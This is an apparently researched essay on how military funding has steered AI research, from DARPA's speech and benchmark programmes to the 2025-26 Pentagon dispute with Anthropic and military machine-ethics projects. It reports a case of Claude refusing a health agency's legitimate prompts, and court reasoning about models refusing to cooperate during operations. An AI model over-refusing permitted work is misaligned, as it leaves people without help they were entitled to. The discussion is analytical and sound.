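*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research that draws on 45 interviews and on archives, quotes Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who pioneered expert systems (programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists). Feigenbaum recalled that "what we all knew about the military could be put in a thimble". He said the researchers' attempts at military justification were so bad that DARPA's staff wrote the passages themselves and attached them to the proposals that went up to DARPA's front office. Stanford's copies didn't contain these passages, and according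 to Feigenbaum the only other people who ever read them were students who obtained them years later under the Freedom of Information Act.

Feigenbaum's experience probably wasn't typical, so it is weak evidence that the demand for military relevance generally changed only the paperwork. Koch and Peterson stress that DARPA protected a small elite, to which he belonged, and he was looking back from 1989.

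Elsewhere the work did change. In 1972 DARPA stopped paying for Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could plan its own actions. Later in the decade, the institute's AI group was building software that let naval officers question databases in ordinary English. In other cases much the same work continued under a new sponsor, as Mansfield had hoped. The National Science Foundation took over DARPA's university laboratories for materials science in 1972.

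It is hard to say how much of this the amendment caused, because AI had also disappointed its sponsors and research budgets were tight. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, wanted practical results regardless of the law. But the amendment changed the rules for every Pentagon project at once, which makes it the closest thing to an experiment in the early history of AI funding. Contrary to what Mansfield wanted, it gave researchers who stayed with the Pentagon more reason to present their work as military, and perhaps to make it so.

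### The speech programme

DARPA's speech understanding programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976, had a target almost from the start. A committee of researchers led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon, one of the founders of AI, wrote it. The target was for a computer to understand continuous speech from several cooperative speakers in a quiet room within five years, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and fewer than 10 per cent of sentences misunderstood. The grammar could be artificial and the subject narrow.

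Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon, met the target in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and correctly interpreted about 95 per cent of its test sentences. Bruce Lowerre, who built it for his doctorate, had combined every sentence the grammar allowed into one large network of sounds. Harpy searched this network for the path that best matched the recording, keeping only the most promising candidates at each step. Programmers still use this technique, called beam search, in speech recognition and translation.

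The other teams did worse. A system from the company BBN understood only 44 per cent of its sentences, but its task was harder because its grammar allowed about 196 next words at a typical point in a sentence, compared with about 33 for Harpy's. The target fixed the size of the vocabulary but specified little about the grammar, so a team could make its task much easier and still qualify.

DARPA let the programme end anyway and didn't fund the successor the researchers wanted. Accounts of the reasons differ. Harpy could understand only the sentences in its network, it was slow on the computers of the day, and officials seem to have hoped for something closer to a usable product. The field also had a bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared the attraction of speech recognition to the attraction of schemes for turning water into petrol. Koch and Peterson treat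 DARPA's programme as a last attempt with the older, rule-based approach to AI, and find little further interest in funding such work until the mid-1980s.

People wanted to build machines that recognise speech long before DARPA funded the work. IBM provides a rough comparison for what DARPA may have changed. Its speech group, under Fred Jelinek, began work at about the same time with the company's own money. The group wanted a machine that could take dictation, and treated this mainly as a statistical problem of working out which words most probably produced the sounds. Most of DARPA's teams wanted a machine that understood requests, and tried to give it knowledge of grammar and meaning.

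That difference suggests that the sponsor affected both the task and the method, but it is only one comparison, and Newell's committee had strong ideas of its own. If DARPA steered these researchers, it steered them towards a target that leading researchers had proposed. The way the programme ended is a clearer lesson for DICE applicants, because Harpy's builders met a numerical target on time and still lost their programme.

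### How shared tests spread

When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s, it changed how it judged results. Until then, it had placed a lot of trust in researchers. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing work, believed in funding people rather than projects. In 1963, DARPA gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a single grant of $2.2 million, much of which went to Marvin Minsky's AI research. By the early 1970s, 20 or 30 leading researchers were meeting for a few days at a time to help the agency plan its next year or two.

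Programme managers often lacked the expertise to tell whether the work was any good. The researchers kept a "code of silence" about each other's failures, according to a DARPA-commissioned history quoted by Koch and Peterson. Managers therefore watched speakers and audiences for signs of nervousness.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed a stricter arrangement in which every team would work on the same problem and DARPA would test their systems on recordings the teams had never heard. The team with the best score would get the grant, but all the teams would have to share their methods.

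His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon and BBN's hidden Markov model, a statistical method of the kind IBM had used. BBN won narrowly, which might have been luck. Five more teams took part the following year, and the statistical approach won decisively. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had looked down on such methods as "dumb engineering".

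The contests measured how many words a system got right. Researchers now usually report the reverse, the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

Suppose someone says the seven-word sentence "Do not open the valve before noon". A system that leaves out "not" makes one error, a rate of 14 per cent. Another writes "Do not open a valve before the noon" and makes two errors, a rate of 29 per cent. Only the first system's error would lead someone to open the valve before noon, even though its error rate is half the second's. Researchers in the 1980s knew that counting words ignored meaning, but they accepted the measure because it could settle arguments that years of debate had not.

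Other parts of AI soon copied the contests, often without DARPA's involvement. A shared problem with a standard dataset and a score became known as a benchmark. Eventually, researchers almost had to set a record on one to publish at the main machine learning conferences.

People who lived through the change disagree about whether it was good. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The oldest remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which required no deliverables or even a statement of work. They used to impress each other with small demonstrations of things no machine had done before. Many placed the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, rather later than Koch and Peterson do. One attributed much of this rise to Anthony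 Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and expected teams to report their metrics every year.

Some interviewees told Gururaja and colleagues that they regretted the loss of funding for ideas that didn't score well on benchmarks immediately. Those ideas included neural networks, which were out of favour until about 2011 and now underlie nearly all AI. Others said that benchmarks had helped people exchange ideas and had made the field give up elegant methods that didn't work. Both views can be right, because a benchmark can quickly expose a bad method and can also end funding for a good one that needs another 20 years of faster computers.

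DARPA promoted benchmarks, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that it had the authority and money to make them the norm. But the idea had other sources. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes Jelinek as a driving force alongside Wayne, and notes that IBM supplied data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, emphasises David Aha, who as a graduate student put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use. Aha later led the evaluation of DARPA's explainable AI programme. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s.

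Machine learning might therefore have adopted benchmarks without DARPA, but the agency's money probably affected how soon this happened and which tasks came first. It also affected researchers who would have preferred to work differently, since anyone who needed a DARPA speech grant had to enter the contest. The evidence for this more limited influence is better than the evidence that the Mansfield Amendment or the 1971 speech programme steered research, because the terms of funding clearly changed, the officials who changed them have explained why, and researchers on both sides of the argument remember the effects.

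The longer-term consequences matter for AI safety, though DARPA contributed less to them. Koch and Peterson argue that a field that rewards only accuracy neglects other qualities, such as whether a result can be explained. They examined 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 and found that deep learning began growing rapidly in 2013 while work on the alternatives stagnated. Some of those alternatives, such as decision trees, are much easier for people to inspect. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which appears to be a later version of their study, adds that opaque models are hard to judge except by their scores, which makes the scores matter even more.

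DARPA's explainable AI programme was an attempt to address the opacity of neural networks, a problem that the agency's own methods had probably contributed to. It would be unfair to blame a 1987 speech contest for that opacity 30 years later, because by then large technology companies had more influence than the government and had their own reasons for wanting bigger models.

Judging work by benchmark scores is still common enough that *Position* (2026) argues machine learning should value ideas instead. According to Koch and Peterson, however, AI made its fastest progress after researchers gave up much of their freedom to choose problems and judge results. Their account challenges the view that steering must be bad for science.

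### Forman, Kevles and the missing comparison

Historians of physics have been arguing about military influence since 1987, when Paul Forman published a long study of American physics between 1940 and 1960. The historian David Kaiser reviewed Forman's funding figures in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Kaiser, 2020). Funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in the 15 years or so from the eve of the Second World War. In 1949, 96 per cent of that funding came from defence-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian body responsible for nuclear weapons. Congress founded the National Science Foundation in 1950 as a civilian alternative, yet by 1954 the defence share had risen to 98 per cent.

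These numbers alone don't prove that sponsors steered research, because a sponsor could pay for all of it without interfering. Forman argued that the money had redirected physics away from understanding nature and towards techniques and devices. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. In his view, physicists thought they were choosing their own problems but were increasingly drawn to ones their patrons could use. Stuart Leslie later made a similar case about Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) summarises it, research went in directions that a more traditional university would not have chosen.

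Daniel Kevles replied to Forman in 1990 that nobody can say the military pushed physics off course without knowing what the course was, and that there is no undistorted physics to compare it with. In his view, physics at any time is what physicists do with the support they can get. Before the war, they had depended on universities, foundations and companies, which also had interests.

Both sides can find support in later accounts. Physics Today's *Cold War science* reports that half of the Office of Naval Research's research and development money in the 1950s went to nonmilitary work, which supports Kevles. The same article describes Benjamin Wilson's argument that an entire field, nonlinear optics, grew out of the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers. That seems to support Forman, since physicists might not otherwise have studied the subject so soon. But nonlinear optics is sound physics,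 so it would be odd to call it a distortion.

The quarrel has lasted partly because Forman wrote of "distorting" effects. Historians were still trading barbs over the word nearly 25 years after the Soviet Union collapsed, according to an essay in Berfrois, an online magazine. Distortion implies that the subject changed for the worse, or at least departed from its proper path, while steering implies only that it would have been different under another sponsor. Kevles's objection is very strong against the claim of distortion. It is mainly a warning about evidence when applied to steering, because when 98 per cent of the money comes from one kind of source, there are hardly any physicists with other funding to compare.

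Kevles, in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science*, recalls that physicists in the early 1980s urged the Reagan administration to pay for a huge new particle accelerator. Congress cancelled it in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its costs had also risen sharply, so the timing isn't conclusive, but it suggests that rivalry with the Soviet Union had been supporting even physics with no military use.

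### Steering in AI safety work

Kevles's objection applies to AI safety with little change. No safety research is free of sponsors' interests. AI companies have reasons to favour work that makes their products easier to sell, and philanthropists support work on the dangers that worry them. Anyone who complains that DARPA distorts the field has to say what an undistorted field would study, and safety researchers have never agreed on that.

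Forman's argument also applies, even to sincere people. A hypothetical researcher takes up interpretability to help people understand AI models, then joins a DICE team and spends three years on controllers that keep agents in their roles. The mathematics is interesting, her students write good papers, and by the end she uses "alignment" to mean adherence to a mission, though no one has told her what to think. Meanwhile, fewer people are working on limits that even the highest commander couldn't remove, because students tend to go where there are salaries.

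The Pentagon is unlikely to have this effect on AI safety as a whole, because it pays for a much smaller share of the field than it did of physics in 1954. Its failure to keep researchers away from deep learning shows how little a sponsor can do when others fund the work it discourages. Its influence should be greatest where there are few other sponsors, which could include research on large groups of agents under attack and departments that depend heavily on defence money.

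The balance of funding could change. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023. Potential value is an upper limit, and the figure covers more than research, so it is a poor guide to what a safety researcher can expect to receive.

Steering is also easier to test than it was for Forman, because researchers now have other sponsors. In the 2026 MURI round, 54 of the 74 teams that sent full proposals were not funded. A researcher could follow the winning and losing teams on the same topic for five years. If the losing teams do much the same work with civilian money, the Pentagon has mostly selected people who already wanted to do it. If they turn to other questions while the winners carry on, the sponsor has changed what people study. Agencies don't normally publish the names of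 unsuccessful applicants, so the Pentagon or the applicants would have to cooperate.

DICE will provide another opportunity to study this at about the end of 2028, when DARPA drops some of the teams. The dropped teams' later papers will show whether they still use DARPA's definition of alignment when someone else is funding them. If they do, they may simply have found the definition useful, so a careful study would have to check whether researchers who never took part in DICE had adopted it too.

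## When the sponsor is also the customer

DICE's teams will build software to DARPA's specification. When the Pentagon instead buys a company's general-purpose language model, the developer has usually already made its main safety decisions. It has trained the model to refuse certain requests, added software to monitor for misuse, and written a usage policy that customers must accept.

A customer can ask the developer to undo these decisions, and it may have more leverage than a research sponsor. A university that loses a grant loses one project, but a company that has a dispute with the Pentagon can lose business with the Pentagon's many suppliers.

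### Four agreements in July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to Harris and Cho's Congressional Research Service brief, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The agreements, unlike research grants, were meant to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what Anthropic was supplying. According to the order, defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work.

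Anthropic had already loosened its rules for these customers. The commercial version of Claude comes with software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the equivalent software only recorded risk scores, and Anthropic couldn't see them. The usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

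Both bans were written promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the bans were in force, so it doesn't seem to have considered them a danger at the time.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes their common theme as "wartime speed". The most relevant here is the six-page AI strategy (Department of War, 2026).

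Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification policies among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but didn't define alignment or say how imperfect it could be.

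The strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by "responsible AI". Since 2020 the department had used five principles, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Hegseth's section on responsible AI mentions none of them as principles. It instead requires models to have no ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and no usage policies that could limit lawful military applications.

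Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo, but he didn't formally repeal the 2020 principles. This leaves their status unclear, including for ASIMOV, the DARPA machine ethics programme that used them as a guide.

To get rid of the usage policies, he ordered standard "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Reports differ on who has to do this, but the memo assigns it to the Under Secretary of War for Acquisition and Sustainment. The 180-day deadline passed on 8 July. The memo doesn't include the wording of the clause.

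### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had already been asking Anthropic for such a term. In autumn 2025 they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to offer AI models to the Pentagon's three million staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

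Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later cited that alternative as a sign that Hegseth didn't regard Anthropic as a threat.

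Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two separate laws. Talks continued, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

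### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results.

In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. Section 3252, the law in her case, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government backed away from that claim after the company gave evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Lin added that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

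On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act while the case continued. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI supplies during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

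The rulings differ largely over the supplier's motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the majority didn't think the supply chain act requires a malicious supplier. The majority thought it was enough that the Pentagon could reasonably fear an AI model refusing to cooperate during an operation, when lives might depend on it. The dissenting judge thought the act requires malice.

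The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused researchers' requests at one agency. Lin found what appears to be the same incident less persuasive. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Reuters. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending in the latest reports before December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably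 take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

For now, the California ruling has removed the wider ban, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reprints these remarks, along with a CNBC report that the military had used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

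### Eight other suppliers and a presidential directive

By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies, including Google and xAI, to use their AI on its classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on national security AI calls this a "historic step" but does not give dollar amounts.

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It applies much of Hegseth's approach across the government. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

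Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" at odds with the directive. That includes work they do as subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

Other parts of the directive would be familiar to safety researchers. It requires national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and tells agencies to prioritize research on all four. Trump defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" to pursue given objectives, which is close to what DARPA wants from DICE. The directive also bans unlawful surveillance and makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement from a privacy campaign group, dismisses the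 directive's assurances about rights as "lip service".

### What the clause removes

An "any lawful use" clause removes a supplier's contractual right to forbid lawful uses. Several other limits remain, though some are less secure than they look.

| Limit on military use | Who sets it | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer | It can no longer forbid any lawful use |
| The Constitution, statutes and the law of war | Lawmakers, courts and treaties | The clause leaves them in force |
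| Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | The clause leaves it in force, but Trump has ordered an update |
| Refusals that come from training | The developer | The clause doesn't remove them, but other terms may |
| The power to switch a model off or alter it remotely | The developer | The June directive tells agencies to prevent this |

Suppose an officer wants a language model to choose targets for a group of drones, with nobody approving each strike. This would break the Pentagon's contract under Anthropic's terms, but not under the new clause, because no American law bans autonomous weapons as such. The officer would still have to comply with Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a senior review of many such weapons.

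But the directive is Pentagon policy, so the customer can rewrite it. Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned suppliers that the result could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Hegseth's board for removing barriers can set aside requirements that aren't in statute, so it may also be able to waive parts of the policy. The supplier would have no say in either decision.

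The word "lawful" also leaves a practical problem, because government lawyers normally decide whether a planned use is legal, often in secret. A developer that can't see how the Pentagon uses its model has little chance of finding out that the lawyers have approved a use it considers illegal.

### Does it reach training?

The clause covers only how the Pentagon may use a model. It can entitle the Pentagon to ask for an attack plan, but if the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, the model will refuse under either contract.

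Other terms bear more directly on how developers build their models, including the rule against ideological tuning. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who runs the Pentagon's contracting policy, issued template language to enforce it. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the templates carry out a 2025 executive order on "woke AI". The order requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

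Depending on the risk, Pentagon officials may ask a supplier about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. If they send written notice of an output that seems to break the rules, the supplier has 15 business days to respond. The guidance makes compliance a material term of the contract, so the Pentagon has grounds to act if the supplier doesn't correct a violation.

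Some of this could help safety. A buyer that asks how a developer trained and tested a model may learn about faults that a sales presentation would leave out. But it is hard to decide which refusals count as ideological. A refusal to pick targets could look the same from the outside whether the model refuses because it often misidentifies people, which is a technical limit, or because it has learned to treat all war as wrong, which is a moral view.

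The Washington ruling goes further than any of these templates. The government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Every developer trains its own models, so that does not distinguish Anthropic from its rivals. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and said the difference was trust. A developer that wants to avoid the same designation could therefore be more careful about criticising the Pentagon and leave its models unchanged.

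### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's central argument is about democracy. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that bind them, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic's public position is that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but this didn't satisfy him.

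Michael says that on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even so, a rule that needs exceptions in an emergency is impractical, because a commander facing a missile attack can't wait for a company to return a call.

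Developers start instead from the principle that a company shouldn't sell a product for a job the product can't do safely. Harris and Cho quote Anthropic's view that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing how these particular models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the military's expertise.

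The Pentagon could reply that it can judge reliability for itself. It and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. The strength of this reply depends on the testing. A developer may have studied a model for months before release, whereas Hegseth wants the military to have it within 30 days and treats some testing rules as obstacles. But the Pentagon knows more about the battlefield, and a developer that has never seen a model handle real targeting data may overestimate or underestimate what it can do.

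Anthropic argued that Claude was too unpredictable for certain weapons, but at the appeals hearing in May, AI's unpredictability also supported the government's case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges suggested this unpredictability, together with the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, could justify excluding the technology from the Pentagon's systems.

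Concerns about reliability do much less to support the ban on surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but a perfectly reliable surveillance system could be even more oppressive. Anthropic's main argument was that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI can do. That is a political judgement, and the Pentagon's claim that elected officials should make such judgements is stronger here than for weapons. However, allowing "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the executive. If the law is out of date, Congress will not have considered the question until it updates the law.

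Whether a supplier's refusal amounts to a veto also depends on whether the Pentagon has alternatives. If one supplier refuses to sell for a particular purpose but other companies agree to, the government still decides what its forces do. Hegseth himself told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them. A refusal is closer to a veto if troops already depend on the supplier's model and no other model is as good, which is presumably why Trump complained in the June directive about dependence on single vendors.

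### Effects on safety research

There is very little evidence that any of this has changed the companies' safety research. The documented effects are on contracts, business and, to some extent, speech.

The clearest change is in the terms of use. Anthropic had already written a looser policy for the Pentagon than for the public, and it gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. Those decisions concerned one customer, and nothing in Lin's account suggests that Anthropic weakened the safeguards on its commercial models, stopped a research project or moved its safety staff to other work.

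Most of the financial pressure on Anthropic came from the threat to its other business, not from the 2025 agreement. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It said more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. These are the company's own figures, and it had an interest in showing harm. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute. According to Adevărul, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. A smaller laboratory that depended on government work might not have been able to refuse.

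Others have predicted broader effects. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

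These warnings are plausible and come from people who know the industry or the government well. But both briefs were written to persuade a court, and neither measures anything. A company would have no reason to announce that it had dropped a study of how its model fails at targeting, or that it had started one because the Pentagon asked hard questions about reliability. The June directive could bring more money for that kind of work, though its research priorities apply to government agencies and depend on what Congress appropriates.

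## Military programmes for machines that reason about ethics

The Pentagon has long paid researchers to work out ethical limits that a machine could apply by itself, although it refused to accept limits written by Anthropic. The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* points out that it began funding research on the ethics of robotic soldiers before governments at the United Nations began debating a treaty on autonomous weapons over a decade ago. Early projects tried to write moral rules into a robot, and later ones tried to make software choose as a trusted person would. The most recent, DARPA's ASIMOV programme, tries to measure how ethically a weapon behaves rather than build a moral machine.

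### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2006 the Army Research Office began funding Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, to study how an armed robot could keep to the laws of war. He described his design in technical reports and in a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The best-known part of the design is the "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes a strike and the weapon, and it can block the strike or change how the robot carries it out.

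It checks a proposed strike in four steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is an enemy vehicle" or "the target is inside a cemetery".
2. It compares these with a list of prohibitions, taken mainly from the laws of war. If the strike breaks any of them, the robot holds its fire.
3. It looks for an order or rule of engagement that positively requires the attack. If there isn't one, the robot also holds its fire.
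4. It searches through the available weapons, aiming points and release positions for a combination that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians and their property. If it finds none, the robot holds its fire.

The robot therefore doesn't shoot unless several conditions are all met, which is a sensible default. Arkin's group tested the governor in simulation, including a scenario based on a 2006 event in Afghanistan. American forces had watched a large group of suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral but did not fire, because the rules of engagement protected cemeteries. When the simulated drone found a similar gathering, the governor withheld permission to fire.

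That result shows that the software applies a rule correctly once it has the right facts, but not that a robot could establish those facts itself. In the simulation, somebody had already identified the people in view as fighters and their location as a cemetery. A real drone would have to distinguish a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or recognise that a man with his hands up was surrendering, and the governor cannot correct a mistake made before step 1.

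The governor also can't judge proportionality, although step 4 appears to. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Suppose a planner enters a limit of three civilian deaths for a certain radar. The governor will permit a strike that it estimates will kill two civilians and block one that it estimates will kill five. The planner has to make the moral judgement, whether three is a defensible limit, before the robot takes off.

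Exceptions are harder to program. A cemetery can lose its legal protection if fighters use it as a firing position. A rule without that exception misstates the law, but once a programmer adds it, the robot has to determine what the people in the cemetery are doing. Arkin presented the system as a prototype and didn't claim it was ready for battle.

His group also built an "ethical adaptor", which simulated guilt. After a strike, the software compared the actual damage with what it had predicted. Unexpected harm raised a guilt score, and as the score rose, the software disabled some of the robot's weapons for the rest of the mission. This is quite a good safeguard, because it responds to evidence that the robot's predictions are unreliable. But it only works after somebody has been hurt, and only if the robot can count the casualties.

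### The Navy's award for moral competence

In 2014 the Office of Naval Research awarded $7.5 million over five years for research on "moral competence" in robots. The grant came through MURI, the university scheme that now funds SOLIR. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University led the project, with partners including Brown University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

The announcement described a medical robot carrying urgent supplies to a field hospital when it comes across a Marine with a broken thigh bone. The robot has to decide whether to interrupt its mission, and then whether it may cause him severe pain by setting the leg in traction to stop internal bleeding. Arkin's governor could not guide these decisions, because no strike is involved and both choices are probably lawful.

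Part of the work was psychology. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Bertram Malle (Brown University), Scheutz and their colleagues asked 316 people online about a runaway train that would kill four miners unless it was diverted towards one. For some participants a human had to make the choice, and for others a robot did. People expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one life for four, and blamed it more if it did nothing.

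A designer could use this result to predict how the public will react to a robot's choice, but shouldn't use it to decide what the robot ought to do. If people expect robots to be more willing to kill one person to save four, a robot that meets their expectations will be popular, but its choice may still be wrong. The participants also judged a simple story in which everybody knew the outcome, while a robot in a war would have to guess it.

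Scheutz's laboratory, with Navy support, also worked on how a robot should refuse an order. *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes a robot that checks whether it knows how to carry out the order, whether it is able to, whether the time is right, whether the speaker has the authority to give the order, and whether the act would break a rule. In a demonstration, a small robot standing on a table refused to walk forward because it would fall off, then walked when the person promised to catch it. This is a better model than silent disobedience for the strike planner that refuses to hit the power station, because the robot gives its reason and a person can supply a missing fact, though it depends on the robot being right to trust the promise.

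### Matching a trusted human

DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, deals with decisions on which experts disagree and nobody can supply a right answer. Its test case is triage, deciding which casualties to treat first when there aren't enough medics. DARPA wanted researchers to identify the attributes that lead trusted people to decide as they do, and then build software with the same attributes, rather than encode rules. Medical professionals would review decisions without knowing whether a human or a machine had made them, and say which decision-maker they would be willing to delegate to.

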